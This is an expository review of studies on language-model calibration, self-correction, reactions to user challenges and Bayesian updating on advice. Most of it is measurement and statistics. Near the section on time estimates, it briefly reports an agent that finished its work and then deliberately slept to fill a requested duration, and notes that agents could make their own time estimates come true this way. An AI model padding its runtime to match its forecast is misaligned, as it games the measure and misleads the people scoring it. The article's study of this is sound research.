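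The instructions also pushed the models towards caution. They included warnings that some contracts were very challenging and that failing an accepted contract meant "you were overconfident and should be more judicious". They included no matching advice for a model that turned down work it could do, and no result would have revealed that mistake, because a model received results only for contracts it accepted. A model that accepted fewer contracts may have been learning from its results or just following the instructions.

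The experiment is better evidence about the models that did not change. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, even though it failed about half of them. It had good evidence that its estimates were too high, and the instructions encouraged it to be careful, so neither good calibration nor compliance explains its behaviour.

The 512 series could also show whether estimates go up after good results. In 74 of them, at least six of the first eight tasks are solvable. A model that started at 60%, accepted all eight and succeeded on at least six should become more confident. The published averages combine these series with the 74 in which at least six of the first eight tasks are unsolvable, so a rise in one group could cancel a fall in the other. Comparing the two groups would help, but a model that sensibly raised its estimate from 60% to 70% would still be scored as more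 overconfident, because the study used every possible series and the ninth task is therefore solvable only half the time, even after eight successes.

### Asking again only after a wrong answer

Many researchers have studied self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer and tries to improve it. The model revises an answer instead of a numerical estimate, but a one-directional design causes the same difficulty. In some early studies, researchers checked the model's first answer against the answer key and asked it to look for problems and answer again only if that answer was wrong.

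Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the model fixes when asked to review them, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy without the key = a + (1 − a)r − ah

accuracy with the key = a + (1 − a)r

If a study uses the answer key to request corrections only when the model is wrong, accuracy can't fall, because the model never gets a chance to spoil a right answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and, when asked to correct itself, fixes 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy would rise to 82% if it were asked to correct only its wrong answers, but fall to 74% if it were asked to correct all of them.

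In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) identified two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, whose reported gains relied on the answer key. They showed how much the key mattered by running similar tests with and without it. The tests used GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The models had up to two rounds of review.

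| Model and test | First answer | With the key | Without the key, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. Some of the differences are small, especially for GPT-4, and it answered only 200 questions on each of the first two tests and 100 on HotpotQA. But GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on CommonSenseQA. The wrong options on that test often look relevant, and the request to find problems may have pushed the model to choose one.

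The gains with the key are less impressive than they look, at least on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so someone who knew that the first answer was wrong could guess among the other four. Two different guesses would include the right option half the time. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, blind guessing would reach 87.9%, close to the 89.7% the model reached. Starting from GPT-4's, it would reach 91%, well above the model's 85.5%.

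The wording of the request could have caused the losses, since asking a model to find problems implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried a more balanced request, telling GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". After two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90% on GSM8K and from 84% to 83% on CommonSenseQA. Llama 2 still abandoned right answers, and its accuracy fell from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K and from 64% to 36.5% on CommonSenseQA.

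An answer key is still useful for testing whether a model can repair an error once told there is one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses one this way, telling models that an answer is wrong but not where the mistake is. The paper labels this condition "oracle verification" and reports it separately. With one method, a small Llama model improved from 20% to 63% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The questions are multiple-choice, so ruling out wrong options could account for part of the gain.

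Newer models can sometimes improve their answers without an answer key. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic problems, two difficult question sets and three word games. They chose tasks where they thought a second look might help, and accuracy or scores rose on most of them. The largest gains were on satisfiability problems, where the model has to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Solutions to these problems are easy to check, even though finding one can be very hard. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went from 61% to 83%, and across the models, self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on average.

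Stav and colleagues also counted changes in both directions. On the satisfiability problems, models changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35% to 34.5%. If the researchers had used an answer key to prevent changes to right answers, the remaining revisions would have raised its accuracy to 47.75%.

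Claude Haiku 4.5 also revised its clue in about 99% of turns in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another pick out certain words. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at the game, so this problem was limited to one model on one task.

Counting changes in both directions can still mislead if the scoring program can't read some of the answers. When a model solves a problem but gives its answer in the wrong format, the program marks it wrong. If the model then repeats the same answer in the right format, the program records a successful correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) studied small and medium-sized models and separated such cases from changes between two readable answers. Format accounted for nearly all of the change in accuracy from self-correction, and only a small part could reflect better reasoning.

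### Challenges that only cast doubt

A researcher can avoid the answer-key problem by challenging every answer, right or wrong. Saadat and Nemzer (2026) did this in *Certainty robustness*. They gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with a single correct answer. After each answer, they tried three replies in separate copies of the conversation: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!", and a request for the model's confidence from 1 to 100.

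When a study uses an answer key to challenge only wrong answers, a request to try again proves that the answer was wrong. Here the same challenge followed every answer, so it didn't indicate which ones were wrong. A good model could treat it as a reason to check its work, but not as evidence of a mistake.

| Model | Right at first, of 200 | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
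|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers after "Are you sure?", but fewer than a quarter after "You are wrong!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 7% after the question and 71% after the contradiction. Which model ranks as more stable therefore depends on which challenge a study uses, so it is risky to call a model stable or easily swayed based on its response to one phrase.

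Saadat and Nemzer usefully distinguish between justified changes (from wrong to right) and unjustified ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy barely changed after "Are you sure?", so without this distinction a reader couldn't tell its response from that of a model that never changed an answer. However, the benchmark's summary score treats both kinds of change the same. It gives one point for a right answer before the challenge and one for a right answer after it, so a justified change and an unjustified one each score one point. The final score is therefore the average of the two accuracies, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "You are wrong!" is the average of 65.5% and 24.5%, or 45.

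The tables also omit changes from one wrong answer to another. A model that replaces a wrong answer with a different wrong answer gets the same score as a model that keeps its original one. So we can't tell how often the models revised their wrong answers, or compare that with how often they revised their right ones.

The confidence scores are also flawed because they don't use a proper scoring rule. A model gains x points for a right answer with confidence x and loses x points for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is q, its expected score is x(2q − 1), so it does best by claiming 100 whenever q is above one half. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13,795. With the same answers, it would have scored 13,800 by claiming 100 every time, but only 11,661 by claiming 84.5, its actual accuracy, every time. Saadat and Nemzer also asked for confidence only after the first answer, not after a challenge,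 so the benchmark can't show whether a user's doubt lowers a model's confidence when its answer stays the same.

The benchmark also has no confirming condition, in which the user says "You are right!" after right and wrong answers alike. Without one, we can't tell why a model changed its answers after "You are wrong!" It might be deferring to the user, in which case it should also keep wrong answers when the user approves of them, or it might be sensitive only to criticism. Nor is there a condition in which the user simply repeats the question, so some of the smaller changes could be ordinary variation between attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's nine changes for the worse and ten for the better after "Are you sure?" would fit that explanation.

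*Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?*, an informal technical report by jbarnes850, objects that the challenges in such benchmarks are always invalid, so a model that always resisted would get a perfect score. Always resisting wouldn't earn a perfect score on this benchmark, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 69 questions wrong at first, so it would have scored 65.5 by never changing an answer. But it is true that neither challenge gives the model a reason to think it made a mistake, so the benchmark can't measure how well models respond to good criticism.

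jbarnes850 tested this with critiques that gave reasons, on 969 science and common-sense questions. Six small open models saw sound critiques of their wrong answers and mistaken critiques of their right ones. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 revised its answer after 99% of the sound critiques and 87% of the mistaken ones. For the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the figures were 64% and 10%.

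Gemma 4 was clearly more selective, but it may not have judged the critiques on their merits. The sound critiques always followed wrong answers, so a model could do fairly well by ignoring the content of a critique and revising whenever it had been unsure of its answer. Every critique was also negative, so the experiment can't show whether undeserved praise would have made the models keep their wrong answers.

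## Are language models overconfident, underconfident or both?

Language models are often overconfident and often underconfident, and the same model can be either, depending on the task. Unsigned scores, such as expected calibration error (ECE), don't show the direction of the error. Michael and colleagues found an ECE of 0.15 both for OpenAI's o3 on a set of logic puzzles and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of true-or-false questions. But o3 solved 96.5% of the puzzles with an average confidence of 81.5%, so it was 15 points underconfident. Gemini got 84.9% of its questions right with an average confidence of 99.4%, so it was 14.5 points overconfident.

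### Hard tests and easy tests

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, meaning that they committed to an analysis before they had the results. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on five existing sets of questions and a new one, LifeEval. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, so the models were nine points overconfident overall. The averages for the separate tests look quite different:

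| Test | What the model does | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Solves logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judges supplied answers, about half of them false | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |
| BoolQ | Answers true-or-false questions | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Predicts people's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
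| SciQ | Answers multiple-choice science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Answers questions about a reading passage | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |

(Weighting these averages by the number of questions gives 81% and 72%, lower than the overall figures of 88% and 79%, but the gap is still nine points.)

The overall gap depends on the mix of tests. With only the last two, the same eleven models would have looked underconfident.

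This pattern is called the hard-easy effect, and psychologists described it in people in the 1970s. Overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and underconfidence appears on easy ones. HaluEval is weaker evidence for it than the other tests, because the researchers supplied the answers and told each model the answers were its own. The 52% accuracy is the share of supplied answers that were true, so no model could have raised it.

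The logic puzzles are better evidence, because they were hard for some models and easy for others. Four models solved at least 95% of them, and their signed gaps ran from −15 to +4 points. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, with gaps from +26 to +55. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, solved about a third of the puzzles and was 89% confident on average.

Not every model was overconfident, even on the hard tests. On the six tests, o3 was never more than two points overconfident, and it was 22 points underconfident on the reading questions.

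LifeEval lets researchers change the difficulty while keeping everything else the same. They give a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and ask it to guess the age at death. The model also states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who has already reached 80, while guessing within one year is very hard for a young adult.

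US life tables give the true chance for any guess. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years,

true chance = sum over ages i from k − r to k + r of S(i) × q(i)

where S(i) is the chance of surviving from the given age to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers can therefore compare the stated probability with a true probability, instead of with a single right or wrong outcome.

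With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true chance did.

Michael and colleagues also fitted a line for each model to show how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy. A slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty, so each point of lost accuracy adds a point of overconfidence. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek R1. It averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others.

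Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. Another model checked the written reasoning and found strong signs of specific table values in 71% of the answers from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found them in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, so memorised tables can't explain that model's slope of 0.18.

### How noise alone can produce the effect

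A perfectly calibrated model can show the hard-easy effect too. Suppose half of its tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 50% success rate. The model correctly judges whether a task is easy or hard three times out of four.

The model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. Three quarters of the tasks that look easy to it really are easy, so it succeeds on 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of that group. It succeeds on 60% of the tasks that look hard. If the model is calibrated, its stated confidence will be 80% on the tasks that look easy and 60% on those that look hard.

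Suppose a researcher who knows the true difficulty sorts the tasks into easy and hard. The model's stated confidence is 80% on three quarters of the easy tasks and 60% on the rest, averaging 75%. Its accuracy on the easy tasks is 90%, so it looks 15 points underconfident. On the hard tasks its average confidence is 65% and its accuracy is 50%, so it looks 15 points overconfident.

This is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does between easy and hard tasks. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect, in people as well as in models. Confidence that is above accuracy on hard tasks and below it on easy ones therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is using its information badly. The researcher should also sort the answers by stated confidence, which in this example would show no error.

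Noise doesn't explain everything in the study, though. In the example, average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so noise creates no overall gap, whereas the real models were nine points overconfident. Each LifeEval question also states the margin of error, so Claude Haiku 3 had the information it needed to lower its confidence for a one-year margin, but it barely did.

When a question is obviously hard, models can be underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included 50 "unknowable" questions in their benchmark, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models tended to give 25% confidence, the chance of guessing right among four options, but many were right more often than that. Perhaps some of the wrong options were easier to rule out than the researchers intended.

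The benchmark also had questions on spatial reasoning, precise calculation and the exact wording of well-known books. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions but strongly overconfident on the spatial and wording questions. Nearly all of its estimates were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, so it seems to have treated most questions as either a guess or nearly certain.

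### Eighteen models estimate their own scores

These studies asked models for their confidence in single answers. A user might instead want to know how good a model is at a whole subject, such as chemistry or law, and whether the model can learn this from users' reactions. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 20 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Each model went through 50 sessions of 50 questions. After each answer, another language model replied, playing a user who was an expert in three of the subjects and had only a vague opinion about the rest.

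The researchers then compared estimates of the model's accuracy in each subject at five levels of information:

| Level | Information available | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A fixed 50% for every subject |
| 1 | The names of the subjects | The model |
| 2 | The questions and the user's replies | The model, or a statistical method |
| 3 | Which answers were right | A program that counts them |
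| 4 | The model's true accuracy in each subject | The model, which only has to repeat it |

They scored the estimates in three ways:

fidelity = 1 − average of |estimate − accuracy|

signed bias = average of (estimate − accuracy)

shape error = average of |(estimate − mean estimate) − (accuracy − mean accuracy)|

Suppose a model's true accuracy in three subjects is 90%, 70% and 50%. If it estimates 70%, 50% and 30%, its signed bias is −0.20 and its fidelity is 0.80, but its shape error is zero because the differences between the subjects are exactly right. If it estimates 70% for all three, its bias is zero and its shape error is 0.13. Fidelity alone can therefore be misleading, since it rises to 0.87 in the second case even though the estimates don't show which subjects the model is good at.

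At level 1, before seeing any history, 11 of the 18 models underestimated their accuracy. The last column of this table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence the models stated in individual answers during the sessions.

| Model | Accuracy | Signed bias of subject estimates | ECE of confidence in single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.9% | −0.046 | 0.033 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | −0.034 | 0.039 |
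| GLM-5.1 | 94.2% | −0.374 | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% | −0.154 | 0.052 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | −0.187 | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −0.059 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −0.682 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.7% | −0.233 | 0.068 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −0.225 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.6% | −0.016 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | +0.008 | 0.132 |
| Qwen-Plus | 82.2% | +0.108 | 0.144 |
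| Qwen-Max | 78.8% | +0.063 | 0.167 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 75.5% | +0.159 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | +0.053 | 0.199 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +0.251 | 0.259 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.7% | −0.028 | 0.357 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | +0.202 | 0.582 |

All ten models with accuracy above 88% were underconfident, and seven of the other eight were overconfident. This looks like the hard-easy effect again, since the same questions are easy for strong models and hard for weak ones.

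Strong models may underestimate their accuracy because they have little room to overestimate it. GLM-5 was right 95.8% of the time, so it could overestimate its accuracy by at most about 4 points but underestimate it by up to 96. Even random errors in its estimates would therefore mostly be underestimates.

The objection probably explains some of the negative biases, especially the small ones, but it can't explain the size of the larger ones. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same accuracy and the same room for error, but their biases were −0.059 and −0.682.

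Claude Opus 4.7's expected calibration error on single answers was about 2 points. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't be larger than this error, so its average confidence was within about 2 points of its accuracy. But its estimates for whole subjects were 22 points too low. Both kinds of estimate have the same ceiling of 100%, so the ceiling can't explain the difference.

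DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average estimate was unusual: about 25%, which is what random guessing would score on four-option questions. Its shape error over the pooled sessions was 0.056, the same as for a constant estimate, so it may have answered 25% for every subject. The prompt asked for an estimate "without any interaction history or task outcomes", and the model may have read this as an instruction to assume it knew nothing about its abilities.

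Yin and colleagues also asked eight of the models to estimate their accuracy in ten categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Pro estimated 86% on average and scored 86%. Claude Opus 4.7, which had underestimated its accuracy on MMLU by 22 points, estimated 75% and scored 76%. GPT-5.4's average estimate was about 84% on both tests, but its accuracy fell from 83% on MMLU to 60% on MMLU-Pro, so its estimate was almost exact on the first test and 24 points too high on the second. Each model answered only 150 MMLU-Pro questions, but a sample of that size can't explain a 24-point gap.

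At level 4, all 18 models repeated their true accuracies exactly, so they can report their performance correctly when someone gives them the figures. They did much worse at level 2, where they had to infer their performance from users' replies. Average fidelity fell from 0.747 without the history to 0.674 with it, and 15 of the 18 models got worse.

The replies weren't very informative. Outside their three subjects, the simulated users mostly thanked the model or asked a follow-up question, and sometimes politely accepted a wrong answer. Even when the researchers used generous rules to identify verdicts, they found one for at most 36% of any model's answers.

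To see how much the feedback was to blame, Yin and colleagues gave three models a verdict on every one of 398 answers. With correct verdicts, GPT-5.5 reached a fidelity of 0.989 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.995. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.835, so it had trouble adding up even a complete and correct record. When the researchers reversed 30% of the verdicts at random, fidelity fell to 0.715 for GPT-5.5 and 0.760 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (It rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B, to 0.886, presumably because two errors partly cancelled.)

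Random mistakes in feedback don't push all models in the same direction. If a model's accuracy is a and a share e of the verdicts are wrong, its record will show an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a model answers correctly 95% of the time and 30% of users' verdicts are wrong, users will mark 68% of its answers right. A model that estimated its accuracy from these verdicts would underestimate it by 27 points, even though users were no more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. A model that answers correctly 30% of the time would have 42% of its answers marked right, so it would overestimate its accuracy. Strong models might therefore come to underestimate their accuracy just by relying on unreliable users.

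### Agents and harder questions

The results for agents look worse. *Blind Spots*, from October 2026, tested three models on two sets of terminal tasks, in which a model types commands to set up software, repair code or process data. Judging from the task descriptions alone, all three were overconfident on both sets, as *Blind Spots* reports:

| Model | Success on TBLite (100 tasks) | Signed gap (points) | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Signed gap (points) |
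|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | +13 | 62.3% | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | +22 | 31.5% | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | +38 | 21.6% | +41 |

The models lowered their estimates for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell, as the hard-easy effect predicts.

Difficulty may not be the only cause of overconfidence. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 73% of the easier tasks and was 13 points overconfident, while GPT-5.4-mini had a similar accuracy on MMLU and overestimated it by only 5 points. The comparison is loose because the models and the kinds of estimate differ. But a task description leaves out much of what can go wrong over dozens of commands, whereas a multiple-choice question is shown in full. On one task involving a server that checks users' login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B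 in none.

Three models is also a small sample, and Tmax-9B is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B. The study included no Claude or GPT models, so it doesn't show whether the models that underestimated themselves most consistently on MMLU would also do so on terminal tasks.

For more models on a wider range of questions, there is Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*. They gave twelve models 38 tasks, from chess problems and translated proverbs to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult academic questions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the ratings into estimated chances of success. These are the signed gaps, in points, for the six models they treated as their main set:

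| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −3 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +10 | +34 |
| GPT 5.2 mini | +11 | +37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +16 | +33 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | +17 | +34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +25 | +49 |

For all twelve models, the gap was higher on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. Claude was the only one with a negative gap on either set.

The gaps themselves are less reliable than the difference between the two sets of tasks. A rating of 9 out of 10 may not mean a 90% chance of being right, and if models use the scale generously, they will look overconfident everywhere. But generous ratings should affect both sets, so they don't explain well why the gap grew by 12 points or more for every model.

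Most of these models look overconfident even on the standard tasks, whereas most of the models in LADDER were underconfident. Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3.2, so we can check whether the difference comes from the models or the tests. Yin and colleagues also recorded its confidence on school mathematics problems, short programming tasks and function calls, where a model must choose the right software tool and fill in its inputs.

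| What DeepSeek-V3.2 estimated | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Its accuracy in MMLU subjects | −2 |
| Its answers to school mathematics problems | −21 |
| Its solutions to short programming tasks | −30 |
| Its function calls | +5 |
| Its answers to the standard tasks in *Beyond Confidence* | +16 |
| Its answers to the hard tasks in *Beyond Confidence* | +33 |

Someone could cite three of these six results as evidence that this model is overconfident and the other three as evidence that it is underconfident.

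It isn't unusual for a language model to be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. Yin and colleagues had confidence figures for 16 models on mathematics, programming and function calls, and 12 of the models erred in both directions. GPT-5.4 was 36 points underconfident on programming and 25 points overconfident on function calls. These figures may be inexact, because the stored records don't always distinguish a failed answer from one that the scoring program couldn't read.

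### Estimates of time and effort

The ten-minute estimate in the coding job was too high, but it underrated the model's speed. What a high number means depends on the quantity:

| Quantity | If the estimate is too high, the model has |
|---|---|
| Chance that an answer is right | Overrated its accuracy |
| Share of tasks it will solve | Overrated its ability |
| Chance that its code contains a mistake | Underrated its accuracy |
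| Number of attempts it will need | Underrated its ability |
| Time it will take | Underrated its speed |

Models mostly overestimated running times in *AgentTime*, as they did in Garikaparthi's tests. People tend to make the opposite error, called the planning fallacy, and expect their own projects to take less time than they do. Calling models "overconfident" could therefore mislead someone into expecting them to underestimate how long their work will take.

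Errors in time estimates also need a scale based on ratios rather than minutes. An estimate for a two-minute job can be hours too long but at most two minutes too short, so overestimates can outweigh underestimates in an average error in minutes. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of estimated to actual time avoids this. For the same job, estimates of ten minutes (five times too long) and 24 seconds (five times too short) then give errors of equal size and opposite sign.

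Ratios can still hide the direction of an error if a researcher reports only their size. *AgentTime* also asked agents to work for a set length of time, and Fable 5.1 missed the requested time by a typical factor of 2.9. That figure combines errors in both directions. Fable ran too long 79% of the time on the shortest request for each task and stopped early 89% of the time on the longest.

An agent also has some control over how long it takes, unlike whether its answer is right. In 14 of 158 reviewed runs, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have finished the task and then explicitly slept. Those runs tested whether it could fill a requested time, but an agent could make its own time estimate come true in the same way. Researchers who score time estimates should therefore check that the agent was still working.

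A model can look overconfident or underconfident depending on which rating researchers use. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models how much effort each task had taken, and treated low effort as a prediction of success. On the standard tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's confidence ratings overestimated its success by 25 points, while its effort ratings for the same answers underestimated it by 12 points.

A single number can also combine two of the errors that Moore and Healy separated: misjudging one's performance and being too sure of that judgement. Michael and colleagues give the example of a student who is convinced that she failed an exam she passed. She has underestimated her performance and is too certain of her estimate. A model that was 99% sure it would score between 20% and 30% on a test, and then scored 93%, would have made both errors. Calling it "overconfident" or "underconfident" without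 saying about what would describe only one of them.

It can be unclear whether a high time estimate is confident or modest, so even a simple correction can be ambiguous. Imagine an agent that says it has a 90% chance of completing a job and will need ten minutes. On jobs like this it succeeds 60% of the time and takes two minutes. A user who tells it "your estimates are too high" is right about both numbers. But if the agent lowers both, it becomes less confident that it will succeed and more confident in its speed. If it instead gives its chance of meeting a deadline, a higher number clearly means more confidence in its speed. The model in the coding job gave only a time, so when it went from ten minutes to three, it was raising its estimate of how fast it could work.

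## Do models give equal weight to criticism and support?

A model has reason to be less confident in its answer when someone disagrees with it and more confident when someone agrees. To compare the two, a researcher has to present both and work out how much each should change the model's confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees.

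The model first chose between the two latitudes. It then saw the question again, with advice that supposedly came from another language model trained on the same data. The researchers varied three things:

- whether the model could see its first answer or only "xx" in its place
- whether the advice agreed with that answer, disagreed with it or was blank
- the adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points

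This makes 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each. Hiding the first answer wouldn't work with people, because they remember what they said.

The adviser was fictional, and the researchers set its advice to either Gemma's answer or the other option. Gemma was right about three quarters of the time, so advice that disagreed with it was wrong about three quarters of the time, even when the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 90%. The study can therefore show whether Gemma followed the laws of probability given the information in the prompt, but not whether its final confidence matched its accuracy.

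Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the raw scores that the model gives to the tokens "a" and "b". Gemma's raw scores made it look too sure, so they divided them by a constant T, called the temperature:

confidence in a = exp(score of a / T) / (exp(score of a / T) + exp(score of b / T))

If option a's score is 6.6 higher than the other option's, the model's confidence in a is 99.9% when the temperature T is 1 and 88% when T is 3.3. T was set to 3.3 because that value gave the lowest calibration error on 40,000 separate questions. Changing the temperature never changes which option has the higher score.

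### How far confidence should move

The researchers compared Gemma with an ideal observer, which starts with Gemma's first confidence and applies Bayes' rule to the advice. If p is the confidence in the first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, then

confidence after agreement = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

confidence after disagreement = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

Suppose the model is 70% confident and the adviser is 70% accurate. Agreement should raise the model's confidence to 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%, and disagreement should lower it to 0.21/0.42, or 50%. A perfect Bayesian's confidence therefore rises by 14.5 points or falls by 20, even though the adviser is equally reliable in both cases.

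The two revisions are equal only in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Agreement adds log(a/(1 − a)) to the log-odds and disagreement subtracts the same amount. For an adviser who is 70% accurate, that amount is always 0.85, but its effect in percentage points depends on the starting confidence:

| First confidence | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% (+20) | 30% (−20) |
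| 70% | 84.5% (+14.5) | 50% (−20) |
| 90% | 95.5% (+5.5) | 79.4% (−10.6) |

A model usually picks the option it considers more likely, so its confidence in its own answer usually starts above 50%. Criticism should then move its confidence further than support does. The expected change is still zero, as the martingale property requires, because agreement is more likely than disagreement. In the 70% example, the adviser agrees 58% of the time, which raises confidence by 14.5 points, and disagrees 42% of the time, which lowers it by 20 points. Both 0.58 × 14.5 and 0.42 × 20 are about 8.4, so the changes cancel on average.

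A researcher who found only that confidence fell by more than it rose would therefore have no evidence of a bias.

### Too much weight on criticism

Kumaran and colleagues avoided this mistake by dividing each change in Gemma's confidence by the ideal change. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. At these ratios, confidence in the 70% example would fall to 18% instead of 50% after opposing advice, and rise to 86% instead of 84.5% after supporting advice.

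They also calculated a signed score, which is the average difference between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's. A positive score means too much confidence. (It differs from the signed gap, which compares confidence with accuracy.) These are the scores for Gemma 3 12B and two other models:

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
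| Blank | Hidden | +0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Blank | Visible | +0.210 | +0.144 | +0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +0.051 | +0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Visible | +0.090 | +0.069 | +0.047 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | Visible | +0.086 | +0.007 | −0.250 |

When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer and received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right, so asking the question again did not harm its calibration. Adding opposing advice left its confidence 30 points too low.

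Gemma also changed its answers too readily. Someone who always picks the likelier option should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than their own confidence. Gemma usually switched even when it had been much more confident than that:

| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | An ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
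|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row is the most striking. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin flip, so its disagreement should have no effect.

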